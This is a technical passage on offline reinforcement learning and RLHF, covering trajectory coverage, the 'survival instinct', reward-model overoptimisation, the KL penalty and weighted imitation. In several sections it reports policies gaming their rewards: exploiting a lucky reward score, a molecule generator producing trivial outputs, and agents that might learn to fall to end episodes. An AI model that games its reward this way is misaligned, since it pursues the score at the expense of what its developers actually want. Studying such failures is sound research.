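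FREEHAND's guarantee depends on how well the data cover whole trajectories, which can be a much stronger requirement than covering each step. Suppose a task has 10 steps and the recorded behaviour takes the right action half of the time at each one. The coverage coefficient is 2 for each step but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the whole trajectory. Zhan and colleagues show that this gap can grow exponentially with trajectory length. They also prove that good coverage of each step is not enough in general, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

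A two-step task shows why. At each step the agent goes left or right, and the dataset contains only left–right and right–left trajectories. If going left always earns 1 and going right earns 0, both trajectories total 1 and labellers split evenly between them. If the rewards are swapped, the totals and labels are the same. The best policy is left–left in the first case and right–right in the second, but a learner cannot tell which case is true from any number of comparisons. A learner that saw the reward for each step could tell after one trajectory of each kind.

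For text, the requirement is hard to meet if rewards can depend on the response in any way. If a good policy makes every token of a 100-token answer only 10% more likely than it is in the data, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. But if rewards depend on a few features, such as accuracy and tone, data on other answers with those features also count, as with action 4 above. Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that takes this into account and can be much smaller. They also show that coverage of individual states and actions can be enough when people compare single actions by their long-term consequences, given a further condition on how clearly the best action stands out.

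Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They first suppose that each trajectory of H steps has one numerical label, its noisy total reward. A pessimistic method then needs a number of trajectories proportional to H⁴/ε² to get within ε of the best policy, and no method can do fundamentally better. The known lower limit for learners that see the reward at every step is H³/ε². When coverage is measured step by step, having only one label per trajectory therefore increases the number of trajectories needed by a factor of H. Their guarantee for pairwise preferences has the same leading dependence on length and coverage, multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model.

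The apparent conflict with Zhan and colleagues' impossibility result probably arises because the two papers assume different data. In Ren and Xie's analysis, both trajectories in each pair come from a single policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. In the two-step task, such a policy would go left or right independently at each step, so left–left and right–right would both appear in the data. A dataset that pools several policies, each with its own fixed pattern of actions, may lack such combinations.

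The positive result also depends on the total reward being the sum of the rewards at each step. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof in which every line must be valid. They show that for a task with H steps, an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even if the data cover every individual step well. For example, if half of the recorded actions at each of 20 steps are wrong, only about one trajectory in a million succeeds, and the failed ones provide almost no information about which step was wrong.

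### Learning preferences from recorded behaviour

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tests preference learning in robotics without collecting new behaviour, using a log of past behaviour that has no rewards. Like Christiano and colleagues, Shin and colleagues use disagreement within an ensemble of reward networks to choose pairs of short clips for a person or a program to label. The reward model trained on these labels scores every step in the log, and an ordinary offline algorithm then trains a policy on the scored log.

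Simple tasks needed few labels. In a small maze, 5 random comparisons followed by 5 chosen by disagreement gave a policy with 93.5% of the performance obtained from the true reward, compared with 78.2% when all the comparisons were random. The method could also combine pieces of recorded behaviour into new behaviour. From random movements of a cart with a pole attached, the agent learned to spin the pole anticlockwise for 190 of 200 steps, compared with 72 in the data. In another task, an agent learned to circle a maze although the data contained no complete circuit.

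Before running these tests, Shin and colleagues checked whether standard benchmarks could distinguish good reward models from bad ones. They replaced the true rewards with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies as usual. The table gives some of the scores for one algorithm, averaged over three runs.

| Task and data | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward |
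|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, mixed data from training | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| Half-cheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

By the measure Shin and colleagues used, an uninformative reward reduced performance by less than 20% on 12 of 17 tasks. On such tasks, a high score is not evidence of a good reward model. For example, with expert data from half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, a policy trained on a learned reward scored 176% of what a policy trained on the true reward did, but a policy trained on a reward of zero also beat the true-reward policy.

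Part of the explanation is that, as Shin and colleagues show, their algorithm turns into behaviour cloning when every reward is zero, and cloning an expert works well. True rewards mattered in the mazes, where the dataset contained journeys to many places and the agent could not learn where to go from imitation alone.

### The survival instinct

A policy trained on the wrong reward can do better than the behaviour in its data, which cloning cannot explain. Li and colleagues found many such cases and traced them to pessimism. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On several hopper datasets, the more pessimistic algorithms beat both the recorded behaviour and cloning with all three replacements, and sometimes beat the policy trained on the true reward.

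The mechanism depends on the recordings stopping when the robot falls, as they do in the hopper task, so the dataset contains nothing about what happens afterwards. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about anything outside the data. Suppose the worst possible reward is −1 per step and later rewards count for 1% less with each step, so that the worst total is −100. Staying upright under a negated reward of −0.5 per step gives a total of −50, so it is the better choice even though the reward for it is negative at every step.

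Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the given reward under a constraint never to leave the data. If every way of staying within the data is good, any reward leads to good behaviour. The effect appears in a small grid world where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Episodes that touched the lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The pessimistic algorithm learned to reach the key under all three wrong rewards, whereas behaviour cloning on the same data failed.

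When training with wrong rewards on hopper and a similar walking task, Li and colleagues removed the records that marked an episode as finished. With those records, an algorithm trained on a negated reward might learn to fall, because a fall would end the episode and prevent any further rewards or losses.

The effect disappeared where the data allowed many ways to survive. All half-cheetah episodes have the same length, so staying in the data does not favour running fast, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Agents with wrong rewards also did worse on hopper data recorded from many different policies. Diverse data allow a better policy if the reward is right, but give less protection if it is wrong. The bias in the data can also work against the designer. If episodes tended to end just after a success, the same caution would teach the agent to avoid succeeding.

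As a control, Li and colleagues recommend training the same algorithm on the same data with zero, random and negated rewards, and crediting the reward only with any improvement over those results. In RLHF, the constant-reward control requires no extra training. A constant reward leaves only the KL penalty in the objective, so the best policy is the reference model itself, and comparing the trained model with the SFT model shows what the whole final stage added. Choosing a control takes more thought when a method trains on stored responses from a stronger model, because those responses could improve the policy even if the preference labels were meaningless.

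### Overoptimisation in language models

*Overoptimisation* occurs when the learned reward rises while true quality falls. It happens in the running example under best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With C's learned reward at 3, the averages are as follows.

| Responses sampled | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
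| 2 | 1.22 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2.30 | −0.30 |
| 50 | 2.99 | −0.99 |

Selecting the response with the highest learned reward from a few samples raises the true reward, because it replaces B with A more often than it selects C. With more samples, at least one is likely to be C, which is then selected, so the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with people at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled the comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the policy was optimised against the smaller models. Two formulas fitted the resulting gold scores:

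best-of-n sampling: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the score is measured relative to that policy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. If a were 1 and b were 0.1, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5 and return to the starting level at d = 10. The formulas summarise experiments with models that are small by current standards, and no theory predicts their exact form.

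Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as an explanation for these curves, since a greedy policy exploits chance errors in the comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) identifies a second cause, which remains even with unlimited labels. A reward model is usually too simple to match human judgement everywhere, and standard training gives it the best overall fit on the SFT model's responses. As the policy changes, a different fit would suit its new responses better, but the reward model is still tuned to the old ones.

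Their remedy refits the reward model to the original comparisons with new weights. A comparison between responses y₁ and y₂ receives the weight

[π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x)] / [π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x)],

where π is the current policy and π_ref the SFT model that wrote the responses. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. If the policy has moved from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, a comparison of A with B has a weight of 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, and any comparison with C has a weight of 0. This method, called off-policy corrected reward modelling, needs no new labels. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues alternate between refitting the reward model and a long run of PPO, and after each round they measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model.

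On the Reddit summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and the corrected method raised this to 73.6% after three rounds. A 6.9-billion-parameter model improved from 64.9% to 79.8% with a related algorithm in place of PPO. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 percentage points. A gold reward model judged these tests, but the summarisation win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final verdicts.

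It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate comparison based on single runs, PPO won 59.6% of the time, moving the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method, which adds the weights, reached 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore came without reweighting. The weights are also very mild in practice. Exact weights would vary enormously between long responses, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into about 1.007.

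Reweighting cannot replace missing data either. In the running example each response has its own reward, so the fit involves no compromise between responses, and giving the single comparison of C more weight leaves C's reward at 3. Training several reward models and using the lowest score is a rough form of pessimism that can help, but models trained on the same lucky label may all overrate C. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it. Without new labels, the remaining option is to limit how far the policy can move towards C, as the KL penalty does.

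## The KL penalty and its origin in offline reinforcement learning

The KL penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Researchers first used it to keep a music generator close to real songs, and then to train chatbots on a fixed set of recorded conversations. OpenAI's work on RLHF cites both. A common justification for the penalty, that it stops a policy from exploiting errors where data are scarce, also comes from the chatbot work, but it is only partly true.

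### Correcting a model without overwriting it

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its own melodies wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. The team wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, and improved the network with reinforcement learning. They regarded the rules as an incomplete measure of good music, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network as π_ref and maximised

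E[r]/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Multiplying this by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of β. The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a prior policy. Earlier work on translation and dialogue also started reinforcement learning from a pretrained network, but let training overwrite what the network had learned.

The team tried three versions of the algorithm, and all of them nearly eliminated the repeated notes. Listeners preferred all three to the original network. But even in this early work, staying close to a pretrained model did not make up for a poor reward. In a second experiment, the network generated molecules as strings of characters, and it could exploit the reward by producing trivial molecules or long carbon chains. The team added further penalties to prevent this. The share of valid molecules then rose from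 30% to 36%, but a measure of how drug-like they were fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

None of this was offline learning, because the network wrote new sequences throughout training and a program scored them.

### Value estimates on a fixed dataset

Many offline methods for control tasks learn a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning moves each estimate towards

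r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. The dataset contains r and s′, but perhaps not the action with the highest estimated value. The network then has to guess that value. Taking the maximum favours guesses that are too high, and each update passes the error back to earlier states.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained two agents on a simulated hopping robot with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other performed much worse in every trial. When the first agent overrated an action, it could try the action and correct its estimate, but the second agent could not, so its errors persisted. Data from an expert did not help either, because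 the agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose values it overestimated.

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second model to propose actions like those in the dataset. The policy makes small adjustments to these proposals and takes the one with the highest estimated value. For finite, deterministic problems, they prove that an idealised version does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any state in the dataset. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that, on several Atari games, a version for discrete actions beat every earlier method in the comparison.

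BCQ and the KL penalty are both forms of *behaviour regularisation*, which keeps a learned policy close to the behaviour in the data. BCQ restricts the candidate actions and then chooses among them without further penalty, much as best-of-n sampling does with whole responses. The KL penalty allows any action the reference policy might take, but penalises changes in how often the policy takes it.

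### Learning from recorded conversations

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put online more than 40 chatbots trained on film dialogue or Reddit conversations, and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. New chatbots then learned from this fixed batch without talking to anyone.

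Each action selected the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000, so the batch could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible choices. The chatbot earned reward mainly for signs that users were enjoying themselves: positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed, and laughter, which the team measured by counting each "ha". It also earned some reward for asking questions.

The first of three baselines was ordinary Q-learning, starting from the pretrained model's weights. The second ran the value network several times with random parts switched off and used the lowest estimate, a rough form of pessimism. The third was a discrete version of BCQ. The three methods being tested all used a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The first used Q-learning, the second replaced its maximum with a smoother average, and the third also averaged several pretrained models to form the reference.

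After training, 90 paid workers chatted with the systems and gave 718 ratings on seven-point scales. The last column of the table is the sum of the ratings for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

| Method | Quality | Fluency | Sum of five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete BCQ | 1.64 | 1.87 | 10.6 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 10.9 |
| Q-learning, lowest estimate | 1.85 | 2.46 | 11.1 |
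| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 14.0 |
| KL penalty, smoother average | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.7 |
| KL penalty, smoother average, several models | 2.60 | 3.47 | 14.4 |

The KL penalty made by far the largest difference. Q-learning without it produced a chatbot that asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, often with nonsense. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

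The pessimism and BCQ baselines could have been stronger. Switching off parts of a network gives only a crude estimate of uncertainty, and the discrete BCQ lacked the original's step for adjusting actions. The KL penalty did prevent the damage that plain Q-learning caused. But when Jaques and colleagues compared their chatbots with the pretrained model, they found that reinforcement learning drew more of the rewarded reactions from users without improving the quality ratings.

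Users could also vote individual replies up or down, but rarely did. A chatbot trained only on those votes scored 2.14 for quality, compared with 2.47 for one trained on sentiment. RLHF avoids a shortage of feedback by paying people to compare responses.

### From chatbots to RLHF

Ziegler and colleagues cite both papers by Jaques as the source of their KL penalty, and Stiennon and colleagues cite the chatbot paper. Both groups kept only the penalty from the earlier method and trained their policies with PPO on newly generated responses, so they did not have to estimate the value of every possible next word from old conversations. Extrapolation error instead arises in the reward model, which can score any response but was trained on only some of them.

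Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, it keeps the policy where the reward model is still valid, and it forms part of the task itself. Their labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, so the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. Only the second reason carries over from offline learning.

Runs with the same β sometimes ended with very different KL divergences from the starting model. For some experiments, the team therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when below. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text.

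### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the policy should maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

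r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories and notes that the result was already known from work that treats control as statistical inference.

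In the running example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The learned rewards are 1, 0 and 3, where C's score comes from a single lucky comparison and its true reward is −1. At β = 1, the three probabilities are in proportion to

0.5 × e¹ = 1.36, 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.40 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01.

Dividing by their sum, 3.77, gives probabilities of 0.36, 0.11 and 0.53. The true expected reward is then 0.36 − 0.53 = −0.17. The table gives the results for other values of β. The last column shows the best policy's expected reward if the reward model were accurate.

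| β | A | B | C | True reward | True reward with an accurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| No training | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A large β protects against a bad reward model but gives up much of the benefit of a good one.

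In practice, training may stop far from this solution. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs, and used β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. The exact solution would then multiply a summary's odds by exp(1/0.03), or about 300 trillion, for each extra unit of reward. No policy gets that far in two million samples, so the length of training must also have limited how far the model moved. On a simpler test with a known reward, PPO fell well short of their estimate of the best achievable result after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

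### Is the penalty a form of pessimism?

In the running example, pessimism, which lowers the scores of options with little data, led to choosing A and earned 1. With the KL penalty, every trained policy in the table earns less than the reference policy's 0.4, and no other value of β would change that. Even best-of-n sampling earned 0.46 with two samples, because it uses only the order of the scores and so isn't affected by how much C's score is inflated.

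This happens because the penalty measures distance from the reference policy and doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. The formula for π* contains the learned reward but not the number of comparisons used to learn it. If 100 comparisons had shown that C deserved a score of 3, the policy at β = 1 would give C the same 53%. A's score is based on 100 comparisons, but its probability still falls from 50% to 36%.

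The KL penalty limits how much harm a reward error can do. If a response's learned reward is too high by e, its odds against any correctly scored response are too high by a factor of exp(e/β). Response C's reward is too high by 4, so its odds against response B are 55 times too high at β = 1 and 7 times too high at β = 2. Without the penalty, the policy would produce only C.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this limit with human judges when they trained policies against an early reward model using a range of values for β. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from the reference policy, labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. A suitable β kept the policy from moving that far, but the team needed human judgements to find that point.

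Defenders of the penalty can reply that distance and uncertainty rise together when the compared responses come from the reference policy, because responses it rarely generates then rarely appear in the data. The data in the running example clearly did not come from the reference policy, which generates C 10% of the time, since only one of the 202 compared responses was C. If the reference policy had generated both responses in all 101 pairs, about 18 pairs would have compared C with A or B. C would have won three or four of them, and its fitted reward would have been far from 3.

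This is a good argument for collecting comparisons on the reference policy's own responses, but projects often use other sources too. Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, human writers and various baselines. With a fixed β, the penalty for a given divergence also stays the same as labels accumulate, whereas a pessimistic margin shrinks. And a response can be rare under the reference policy even though its reward is well estimated, because the data cover other responses with the same features.

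A further problem remains even if every comparison comes from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the KL penalty grows too slowly to keep up with the uncertainty. How well a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to a new policy π depends on

C(π) = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over responses from π. The average error in the reward under π is at most √C(π) times the typical (root-mean-square) error under the reference policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which is a much smaller number when the ratio is large.

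The table shows both measures for two cases in which a policy writes one particular response half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| How often the reference policy writes the response | KL divergence | C(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 | 2.8 | 250 |
| Once in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 250,000 |

In the second case, the data contain a thousandth as many examples of the response, but the KL penalty is only slightly more than twice as large. If the reward model mistakenly gives such a response a high score, the error can easily outweigh the increase in the penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself, and prove that this gives the same kind of guarantee as pessimistic methods.

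Experiments also suggest that the KL penalty is less important than its theoretical role implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a finding that, at a given distance from the starting model, an explicit KL penalty raises the learned reward but not the true reward. If so, stopping training early would protect quality about as well. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift from the starting model even without a KL penalty.

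### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty differently. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each response. In the running example at β = 1, the prior for A, B and C is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The evidence favours C over B by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the posterior is 0.36, 0.11 and 0.53. The identity J = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*) shows that RLHF trains the model to approximate this posterior, which statisticians call variational inference.

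On this view, the penalty would be needed even if the reward model were perfect. Maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the single best response, or shares it among those that tie for best. A model asked for a short story would then write the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and argue that it is undesirable in a language model, even if the story is good. The posterior keeps some of the reference policy's variety.

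The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A developer who wants a model never to swear could define a target distribution by taking the reference policy, setting the probability of every response containing a swear word to zero, and rescaling the rest. They could then train a model to match that distribution, or sample from the reference policy and resample whenever a response contains a swear word. If the result is bad, either the target was wrong or the method failed to reach it.

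Korbak and colleagues go further and suggest that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for this kind of training. They note that maximising reward without the KL term leads to collapse, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. This shows that the KL term matters, but it doesn't establish which description is right, because the same formula also describes an agent maximising reward minus a penalty. They also acknowledge that their account helps little in choosing settings such as β and does not explain why reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

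This Bayesian method does not account for uncertainty about the reward. Its prior and posterior are distributions over responses, and it treats the learned reward as evidence without considering how reliable it is. If C gets its score from one lucky win, that score therefore has as much influence as the same score earned through a hundred deserved wins. A Bayesian treatment of the reward would require a second distribution, over possible reward functions.

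### When the reference policy should move

The formula for π* describes the policy that training should reach. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed reference policy can make reaching it extremely slow, even when the reward is exactly right.

They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO derives. In its simplest form, the policy has one adjustable score for each response, and each step changes that score in proportion to

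π(y | x) × (r(x, y) − average reward).

A response that is already common therefore gains probability faster than a rare one, even if the rare one is slightly better. Suppose a prompt has an excellent response worth 1, a good one worth 0.95 and a wrong one worth 0, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The expected reward is 0.865. It rises even as the excellent response becomes rarer, because for every 0.01 of probability that the good response gains, 0.0085 comes from the wrong response and only 0.0015 from the excellent one.

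The loss is slight and temporary in this small case, but Huang and colleagues construct one in which it is severe. The starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6, so sampling would find it in about six tries. During training, that probability falls to almost nothing even though the expected reward keeps rising. They call this *coverage collapse*. The policy then hardly ever produces the best response, so it gets almost no signal to make that response more likely. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Each update is calculated exactly, so sampling noise does not cause this result.

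A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty's coefficient β has to be small, roughly in proportion to ε, for the policy to get within ε of the best reward. A penalty that weak starts to pull the policy back only after the best response has become extremely rare.

The remedy is to use a strong penalty but keep moving the reference policy. Training runs in rounds, and at the start of each one the latest policy becomes the new reference. If every round reached its exact solution, the policy after t rounds would be in proportion to

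π_ref(y | x) × exp(t × r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the original starting model. Each round makes only a modest change, but the changes add up, and the best response never becomes less likely. Real training only approximates each solution. Huang and colleagues prove that if the approximation is close enough, then for most prompts every policy along the way gives the best responses at least half as much probability as the starting model did. After T rounds, the shortfall in reward is at most β ln(2K)/T, where K is the average number of tries the starting model needs to produce a best response. With K = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, that is about 0.025.

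Several developers had already adopted the practice. Huang and colleagues cite the training procedures of DeepSeek and the Kimi models, as well as ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs. ProRL's developers found that the penalty towards a fixed reference could dominate training and slow progress. Other recent recipes, including Olmo 3's, drop the penalty, and the theorem on coverage collapse applies to that case too.

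The proof shows that collapse can happen, not that it is common, because it uses a constructed problem with a single prompt. The full guarantees for the remedy assume a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features. The analysis also treats each response as one action, so it does not cover agents that act over many steps.

For RLHF, the more important assumption is that the reward is correct. The formula for t rounds matches that for a single round with β divided by t, so resetting the reference policy gradually removes the limit on how far the policy can exploit an error in the reward. In the running example, one round at β = 2 earns a true reward of 0.22. A second round lowers it to −0.17, the same as a single round at β = 1, and after ten rounds the policy writes C more than 99.9% of the time. Resets therefore suit tasks where a program can check the answer. With a learned reward,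 moving the reference policy is much safer if the reward model also improves between rounds, either with new labels or, as Ackermann and colleagues tried, by refitting it to the old labels.

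## Offline training on scored responses

In RLHF with PPO, the model generates new responses throughout training. A developer who already has stored responses, each scored by a person, a program or a reward model, can train on those alone. Researchers in control had already developed methods for this kind of data, and three families of them have been applied to text. Weighted imitation trains the model to copy good responses more strongly than bad ones. Conditioning gives the model a measure of each response's quality as an input. Value learning estimates what each action leads to later on. All three are closely related to plain imitation.

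### Imitation with weights

Under the KL penalty, the best policy π* gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). PPO moves towards π* by sampling from the policy in training. The alternative is to treat π* as a demonstrator and clone it, which means minimising

KL(π* ‖ π) = constant − Σ π*(y | x) × ln π(y | x).

Putting the formula for π* into the sum turns it into

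(1/Z(x)) × Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) × ln π(y | x).

This is an average over responses from π_ref, so stored responses are enough. The factor 1/Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Without it, the loss on a dataset is

L(π) = − Σ exp(r(x, y)/β) × ln π(y | x),

which is the SFT loss with a weight on each response.

In the running example, ten people wrote five As, four Bs and one C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. At β = 1 the weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the five As count as 13.6 answers, the four Bs as 4 and the C as 0.37. A model fitted to these totals gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.76, 0.22 and 0.02. Its expected reward is 0.74, compared with 0.4 after ordinary SFT.

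In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived this method for simulated robots. They replaced the reward in the exponent with the *advantage*, R − V(s), where R is the total reward that followed an action and V(s) is the average total from that state in the data. Subtracting V(s) stops states with generally high rewards from dominating the training and leaves the relative weights of actions in the same state unchanged. Learned rewards for text need this correction even more, because comparisons determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. Without it, if all the responses to one prompt scored 5 higher than those to another, they would weigh e⁵, or about 148, times as much at β = 1.

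On fixed datasets of a million steps per task, the method matched or beat the policy that collected the data. It also did about as well as BCQ, which is considerably more complicated. Plain cloning often beat standard reinforcement learning algorithms on the same data. Peng and colleagues attribute the method's stability to training only on actions in the data, without estimating the value of other actions.

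### Keeping only the best responses

A large β makes all the weights nearly equal, which gives SFT. As β shrinks, the weights become more unequal. At β = 0.1, one A outweighs one B by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and as β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring response to each prompt counts. This limiting case is *filtered imitation*, which keeps only the best responses and runs SFT on them. When the model generates the candidates itself, the procedure is usually called *rejection sampling*, and it trains the model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n sampling would have picked from several.

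Filtering does not protect against a wrong score. If the reward model gives C a score of 3, as it did after one lucky comparison, the filter keeps C and drops the five As. But the damage is limited to recorded responses, whereas PPO can search for new ones that the reward model overrates.

Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) combined filtering and weighting for language models in *Leftover Lunch*. Their method, A-LoL, trains a small network to predict the average score that the SFT model would earn on each prompt. It subtracts this prediction from each stored response's score to get the response's advantage, discards responses with a negative advantage, and weights the rest by their advantage. It also multiplies each weight by the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), kept within fixed limits. In the running example, the SFT model averages 0.4, so the advantages are 0.6 for A, −0.4 for B and −1.4 for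 C, and only A is kept. Setting both the score and the ratio to 1 reduces the method to SFT.

The main test used 143,000 conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, the methods earned these average scores from a separate reward model:

| Method | Replies used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Preferred | 51.9 |
| Imitation weighted by score | Preferred | 54.8 |
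| A-LoL, four versions | About two-thirds of the preferred | 56.4 to 57.9 |
| DPO | Both in each pair | 58.6 |
| PPO | Newly written | 48.0 |

DPO's replies were one and a half times as long as SFT's, and less varied. In a small human evaluation, the basic version of A-LoL won 53.5% of helpfulness comparisons against the dataset's preferred replies, and DPO won 47.8%. With fewer than 140 comparisons each, chance could easily produce that difference. PPO did worse than SFT and its replies were less than half as long, so its training had probably gone wrong, and the result is not good evidence against PPO.

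A-LoL could also learn from poor data. Baheti and colleagues trained it on 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies, of which it discarded 48%. The four versions trained on these replies scored between 3.13 and 3.18 out of 5, compared with 3.15 to 3.28 for versions trained on popular replies and 2.87 for the starting model. The same five automatic scorers produced both the training reward and the test score, so the true improvement may be smaller.

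Filtering discards anything a model could have learned from the rejected responses. *ReflectRL* (2026) points out that developers who train on a stronger model's reasoning typically throw away its failed attempts, although much of the reasoning in them is well structured. A model that has seen only successes may also not know how to recover from a mistake. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning substantially improved two small models' ability to recover from wrong reasoning, even though further SFT on successful solutions had stopped helping. The paper suggests that this is because reinforcement learning exposes a model to its failures and rewards it for recovering.

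### Asking for a good response

Conditioning trains on all the data, good and bad, with each example labeled by its score. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to control, using the kind of network that underlies language models. Each trajectory becomes a sequence in which every state is paired with the total reward still to come, and the network learns to predict the next action. To use the trained policy, a person sets a high target for the total reward. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the target, and the network predicts the next action given the remaining target.

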